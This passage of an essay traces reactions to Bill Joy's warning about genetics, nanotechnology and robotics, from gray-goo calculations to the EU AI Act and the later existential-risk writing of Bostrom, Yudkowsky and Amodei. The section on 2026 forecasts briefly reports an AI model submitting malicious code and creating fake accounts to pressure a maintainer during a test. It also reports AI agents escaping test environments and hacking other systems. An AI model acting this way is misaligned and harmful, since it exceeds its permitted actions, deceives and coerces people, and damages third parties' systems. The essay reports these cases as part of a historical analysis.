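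The idea is hard to test, because when a disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have worked or the danger may never have existed. A test would need evidence that people did something because of the warning. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, reports that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. But governments never imposed one, and runaway nanomachines still did not appear.

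Brown and Duguid wanted society to create "radically new institutions", as Americans had done in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb. By contrast, they described Joy's solution as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work. This was unfair to Joy, who had also proposed international inspections. They didn't say what the new institutions would do.

### Dertouzos, Gilder and Kurzweil's exponential argument

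Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought people were too bad at predicting the effects of technology to decide what to give up. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he pointed out that the US government funded the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to save money on computers, but it succeeded because it let people share information. He also denied that faster chips would become smarter: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He wanted to continue the research and stop only when danger was imminent. But if people predict so badly, they may not recognise the danger in time to stop.

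George Gilder, a technology writer, and Richard Vigilante made a sceptical case from the political right in "Stop Everything . . . It's Techno-Horror!", published in The American Spectator in March 2001. Kurzweil agreed with them that relinquishment was a mistake but thought they were wrong to doubt that the dangers were possible.

Kurzweil made the same complaint about Dertouzos in a published exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He argued that most people take an "intuitive linear" view, expecting change to continue at today's pace. He thought the pace was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as roughly 20,000 years at the current rate. He added that replication does not require intelligence, since software viruses already replicated without it. He said nanotechnologists expected self-replicating machines in the 2020s or sooner.

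Dertouzos replied that people hardly change even as the number of transistors they use grows. His laboratory's programs could understand speech only on narrow subjects, such as the weather or airline bookings, and he thought nobody had grounds to say whether machines would ever become intelligent.

Kurzweil's argument is a good answer to someone who projects today's pace forward, but not to Brown and Duguid. They knew that digital technologies grew exponentially, but doubted that growth in one quantity, such as computing power, would bring about all the other steps.

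### How fast could gray goo spread?

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, answered Joy with a calculation. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, cites Joy's essay as its first reference. "Ecophagy" means eating the biosphere. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The smallest machine that could live on any biological material would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds.
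2. Such a machine would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the carbon in living things could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. With unlimited exponential growth, the time needed is 100 seconds × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass), or about 7,600 seconds. That is just over two hours.
3. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker who released them at a million places could cut this to 40 minutes.
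4. Building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer. If the machines kept the warming to about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would give themselves away sooner by their heat.

Because of the heat, people might have time to stop a disaster that would otherwise take two hours. This result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Freitas noted that machines might in theory release a thousandth as much heat, and the last doubling could then take only about 1,000 seconds, but nobody had a design that efficient. He also considered airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon dioxide. These could go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to all of it in about three and a half hours, although sensitive dust monitors might detect them earlier.

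Early detection is useful only if a defence is ready. Against the airborne machines, Freitas imagined launching 88 kg of defensive robots from each of a million sites to sweep the whole atmosphere with a fine net. Joy repeated his earlier objection to defensive shields, and Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying in late 2000 that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy one. Freitas also recommended using satellites to watch the Earth for hot spots and immediately imposing an international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate on their own. Such a moratorium is a form of fine-grained relinquishment.

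Transhumanists on the extropians mailing list had mixed reactions to Freitas's paper. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had too often been about generalities, but had several concerns about the paper. Another subscriber thought that nanotechnology would first produce better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons, so even if Freitas were right in every detail, people would have to survive those before gray goo became a problem.

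### The forecasts in 2026

Developments up to 2008 supported the sceptics. That year, in *Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer*, an article for Wired's fifteenth anniversary, Lucas Graves reported that none of Joy's three technologies had reached the level his scenario required.

Brown and Duguid are still right about nanotechnology. More than halfway through the 2020s, nobody has built a self-replicating assembler. One reason may be that simpler factories could do the same work, which leaves "little incentive" to build an assembler, as Drexler wrote in a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote.

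Brown and Duguid were wrong about how long language would remain out of reach. By late 2026 AI models could discuss almost any subject, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Learning is harder to compare, because models learn mostly in training, from far more text than a child ever hears. But a five-year-old is no longer a useful standard for most of the models' work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, a task no child could attempt. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain.

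Lacking a social life also turned out to be less of a handicap for machines than Brown and Duguid expected. Models learned language from what people had written, without growing up among them. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, which takes some social skill. The institute had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test and reported no resulting harm.

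Kurzweil's exponential argument proved much more accurate for AI than for nanotechnology. Much more computing power, together with new training methods and huge collections of text, produced the language abilities that Dertouzos doubted, but the added computing power has not produced a practical design for a self-replicating nanomachine.

### Has society put a brake on AI?

Brown and Duguid's prediction that society would respond has partly come true for AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

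But society can also relax its restraints on a technology. Six days before those powers began, an amendment came into force that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, effective from 2 December 2026. The EU thus acted quickly against a harm people could already see, while delaying precautions against less certain ones.

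The powers over general-purpose models may soon get their first serious test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts this kind of testing as research.

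So far AI has not slowed to a crawl the way nuclear power did, although some companies have announced delays of their own. Any investigations would also come after the hacking, just as the StarLink losses came after the contamination. A response after the fact would be too late to prevent the irreversible accidents Joy feared.

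## What did later writers on existential risk take from Joy?

Most later writers on existential risk agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected relinquishment. They cite him less often than the similarity of their arguments would suggest, partly because they had read some of the same earlier books he had, especially Drexler's on nanotechnology and Leslie's on human extinction.

### Yudkowsky in 2001 and 2025

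In February 2001 a subscriber to a mailing list mocked Joy for writing that humanity was close to "the further perfection of extreme evil". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied on 17 February that Joy was "perfectly right", because evil advances along with technology, and that the threats were "more or less real". He objected only to Joy's "unworkable" remedies, which he attributed to panic. He wrote that if aliens landed, Joy would run in circles screaming while the Men in Black asked the aliens for their passports. The post is one paragraph long and doesn't explain why the remedies would fail.

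Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that hoped to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He later decided that building one would probably kill everyone. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, who by then ran the renamed institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, with monitoring of advanced computer chips. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, a limit on knowledge much like the one Joy wanted.

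Yudkowsky's halt brings him closer to Joy's view, but it is narrower and relies on a different kind of enforcement. It covers only AI, not genetics or nanotechnology. Joy also feared technologies that would need no large facilities, whereas training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors would have something to look for. The treaty is therefore closer to nuclear arms control than to a ban on knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

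### Joy in Bostrom's 2002 paper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its usual definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Existential risks are the ones that affect everyone and allow no recovery. Bostrom presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001.

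Bostrom mentions Joy in three places in his paper. In a note to his list of sudden disasters, he recommends Leslie's "excellent book" and adds that the controversy around Joy's article "also drew attention to some of these issues". He also includes the article in his references and thanks Joy, among others, for discussions that helped the paper. Bostrom had therefore read Joy and talked to him, but he credits him with publicity rather than any particular argument, and never uses the word "relinquishment".

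Bostrom came closest to Joy's essay when he wrote that nanotechnology could be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no rare isotopes or large factories. This resembles Joy's idea of knowledge-enabled mass destruction, but Bostrom cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book that Joy had also read.

For AI, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky. Joy had feared that robots would compete with people for resources, while Bostrom worried that programmers might give a superintelligence the wrong goal. If it were told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

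Bostrom also ranked sudden disasters roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and engineered disease fifth. Accidental gray goo was only sixth, because he thought careful engineers could prevent it with precautions like the Foresight Institute's. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

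Bostrom was closest to Joy in arguing that some disasters leave no chance to learn from mistakes. Joy had argued that some accidents are too large to permit even once, and Bostrom extended the point to every existential risk. People learned to manage epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by surviving many of them. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster, so people have to foresee it and act to prevent it.

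Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. This figure is not comparable with the 30 percent that Joy took from Leslie, because Leslie's covers only extinction within five centuries. Bostrom set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but never achieve most of what they could have.

### Why Bostrom preferred to change the order of inventions

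Bostrom doubted that bans would work, because of the same features of the technologies that had alarmed Joy. If an invention promises large profits, someone will probably develop it. If it needs no rare materials or large plants, inspectors will miss some of the people working on it. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do little harm, but a single breach of a ban on machines that replicate in the wild could be fatal, so that ban would have to be "100% watertight".

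Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain information generated by an open research programme, however dangerous it was. He had a recent example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work.

His alternative was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first. In biology, for instance, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Suppose terrorists could make a certain virus in ten years and a vaccine would take fifteen. Delaying the virus by three years and speeding up the vaccine by two would close the gap. An imperfect ban might achieve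 that delay, even though it could not prevent the virus permanently.

The policy works only if a defence is possible. Joy had rejected defensive shields, and Bostrom thought a destructive nanomachine would be much easier to build than a defence against it. Governments would also have to recognise dangerous work in advance, which the mousepox case suggests is difficult, because the researchers thought they were doing pest control.

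Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, nearly the opposite of what Joy wanted. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it sooner would help with everything else. It could advise on policy, for example, and shorten the wait between the first dangerous nanomachines and an adequate defence. But a superintelligence only helps if it has the right goals, and hurrying leaves less time to get them right.

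Bostrom's definition gave him another reason to oppose a permanent halt, because a disaster can count as existential without killing anyone. If people survived but never became "posthuman", with far greater abilities and longer lives, he would say that humanity had lost most of its potential. This could happen because the engineering proved too difficult, which he called technological arrest, or because a world government stopped progress for good. A permanent worldwide ban on all of GNR would have much the same result, but a ban on engineered plagues would not, since it would leave nearly every other line of research open. Classifying a permanent halt as an existential disaster depends on a transhumanist view of human potential, so someone content with a peaceful and healthy civilisation of ordinary human beings has no reason to call it a catastrophe.

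Bostrom was nevertheless willing to enforce controls much more harshly than Joy. He imagined that a laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, a machine that makes objects atom by atom. In this scenario, plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, no defence existed, and other laboratories would soon catch up. Bostrom thought countries should restrict and monitor the use of assemblers until a defence was ready. If a country refused and persuasion failed, a coalition or even one powerful state should use force against it, even if it had attacked nobody. He suggested that the attackers might compensate its people afterwards.

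These controls would be temporary, which makes them easier to reconcile with his doubts about bans. But a single escaped replicator could still destroy the biosphere while they lasted, so they would need to be as reliable as permanent ones.

### Rees, McGinnis and the Future of Life Institute

The cosmologist Martin Rees took the subject to a wider public in 2003 with *Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour* (New Statesman, 2014). Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century. He covered AI, biological weapons and nanotechnology, as Joy had, and added experiments in high-energy physics. Other scientists had already identified all of these dangers, so the overlap alone is not evidence that he got them from Joy.

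Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field from Bostrom's paper and single out Leslie and Rees among its other founders. They treat Joy's essay as an eloquent warning, quoting his definition of relinquishment and his hope for a society "whose foundation is altruism". They then point out that this was difficult for the transhumanists who shaped the early field, because the future they wanted might require the technologies Joy wanted to give up. People who study the regulation of technology have also kept reading Joy, and Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach reprinted his essay in a 2017 anthology on the ethics, law and governance of emerging technologies.

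John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, explicitly rejected Joy's remedy. In *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), he argued that a ban on AI would fail because AI has both civilian and military uses and researchers could easily hide the work. He expected little from Joy's oath for scientists because governments could pressure them, profits could tempt them, and many would not know beforehand which research would prove harmful. He also applied More's disarmament argument to AI, saying that because AI was central to military power, giving it up would "empower the worst nations on earth".

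McGinnis wanted governments to support "friendly" AI so that it would emerge before more dangerous kinds, which is a form of differential technological development. Like Bostrom, he expected AI to help people deal with the risks of nanotechnology and biotechnology. His point about hidden research is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on monitoring researchers, but less of a problem for one that relies on monitoring chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

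There is little evidence that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, drew directly on Joy. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, told Edge that he came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky and then meeting him in 2009. He does not mention Joy, and his example of good early research is a Manhattan Project report on whether an atomic bomb could burn up the atmosphere.

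The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, discusses relinquishment in *Life 3.0* (2017) without naming Joy. In a passage headed "Technological Relinquishment", he names the environmentalist Bill McKibben as a leading proponent. He argues that only a global totalitarian state could enforce broad relinquishment, because any country that kept the technology would grow rich and powerful enough to take over, and adds that Kurzweil and Drexler came to the same conclusion. Tegmark may have picked up the word from Kurzweil, who had been arguing with Joy about relinquishment since 2000, in which case Joy's influence on him was indirect.

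In 2023 the institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. The letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous as precedents for a pause. It did not cite Joy or use his favourite precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons. A call for a pause does not by itself show his influence, since people can want to stop a technology for many reasons.

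### How Amodei changed the argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the fullest later use of Joy's essay in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He takes the title of his section on mass destruction, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy, and quotes at length Joy's passage on weapons that need no large facilities or rare materials. In a note, he says that he read Joy's essay when it first came out and that it had "a profound impact" on him. He finds it prescient and compassionate but too pessimistic, and he rejects "broad 'relinquishment' of whole areas of technology". Like Kurzweil and More, he attributes to Joy a wider ban than Joy had clearly proposed.

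Amodei takes Joy's passage to mean that mass destruction requires both motive and ability. Joy had written mainly about ability, which he expected to spread as tools became cheap. Amodei agrees that the materials for biological weapons are now much easier to get, but he thinks the necessary expertise is still scarce and that this scarcity has kept people safe. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, so few people have both the skill and the desire to kill strangers.

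One exception Amodei gives is Kaczynski, whose writing had unsettled Joy. Another is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Seiichi Endo, a member who had trained in virology, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but the leader was Shoko Asahara.) Endo's failure suggests that making such weapons also takes a great deal of practical skill, which Joy's phrase "knowledge-enabled" leaves out.

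Amodei fears that AI will supply this skill. Genomes are already public, so he worries less about a model that provides one than about a model that guides an average person through weeks or months of laboratory work and helps when something goes wrong. A disturbed loner could then have a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons for restraint. Joy had mostly treated engineered disease and intelligent machines as separate dangers, but Amodei thinks AI makes engineered disease more likely even if it does exactly what people tell it to do.

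He has some evidence about ability. By mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2005, Kurzweil and Joy had wanted scientists to stop publishing that virus's genome.

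The evidence about motive is weaker. Amodei concedes that violent people may lack the patience for months of work, or may dislike a weapon that could infect them, and he thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes possible. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict his claim that ability and motive rarely go together. He replies that difficult attacks succeed only when able people attempt them, so successful attackers are a misleading sample. That is reasonable, but it also means that those attackers can't be used to confirm his claim. His better argument is that an attack requires only one person with the motive, among millions of people over several years.

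Most of the attacks Amodei describes would kill millions of people rather than everyone, which is a more modest claim than Joy's. The main exception is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing enzymes might be unable to break them down, so in the worst case they could spread without limit and destroy all other life. This is the nearest thing in Amodei's essay to gray goo. In 2024, scientists including some who had worked towards mirror cells warned of this danger. Their recommendation that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed them to be safe is a clear case of fine-grained relinquishment.

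Amodei's remedies for biological weapons partly resemble Joy's. He expects defence to remain harder than attack, and he cites the treaties against biological weapons as a hopeful precedent, although he is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI. He also wants AI companies to block dangerous answers. Anthropic does this with filters, which account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

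But Amodei rejects giving up AI itself, writing that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on. He would rather deny those governments advanced chips and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But McGinnis made much the same argument in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that it would not be enough for one company or country to stop alone.
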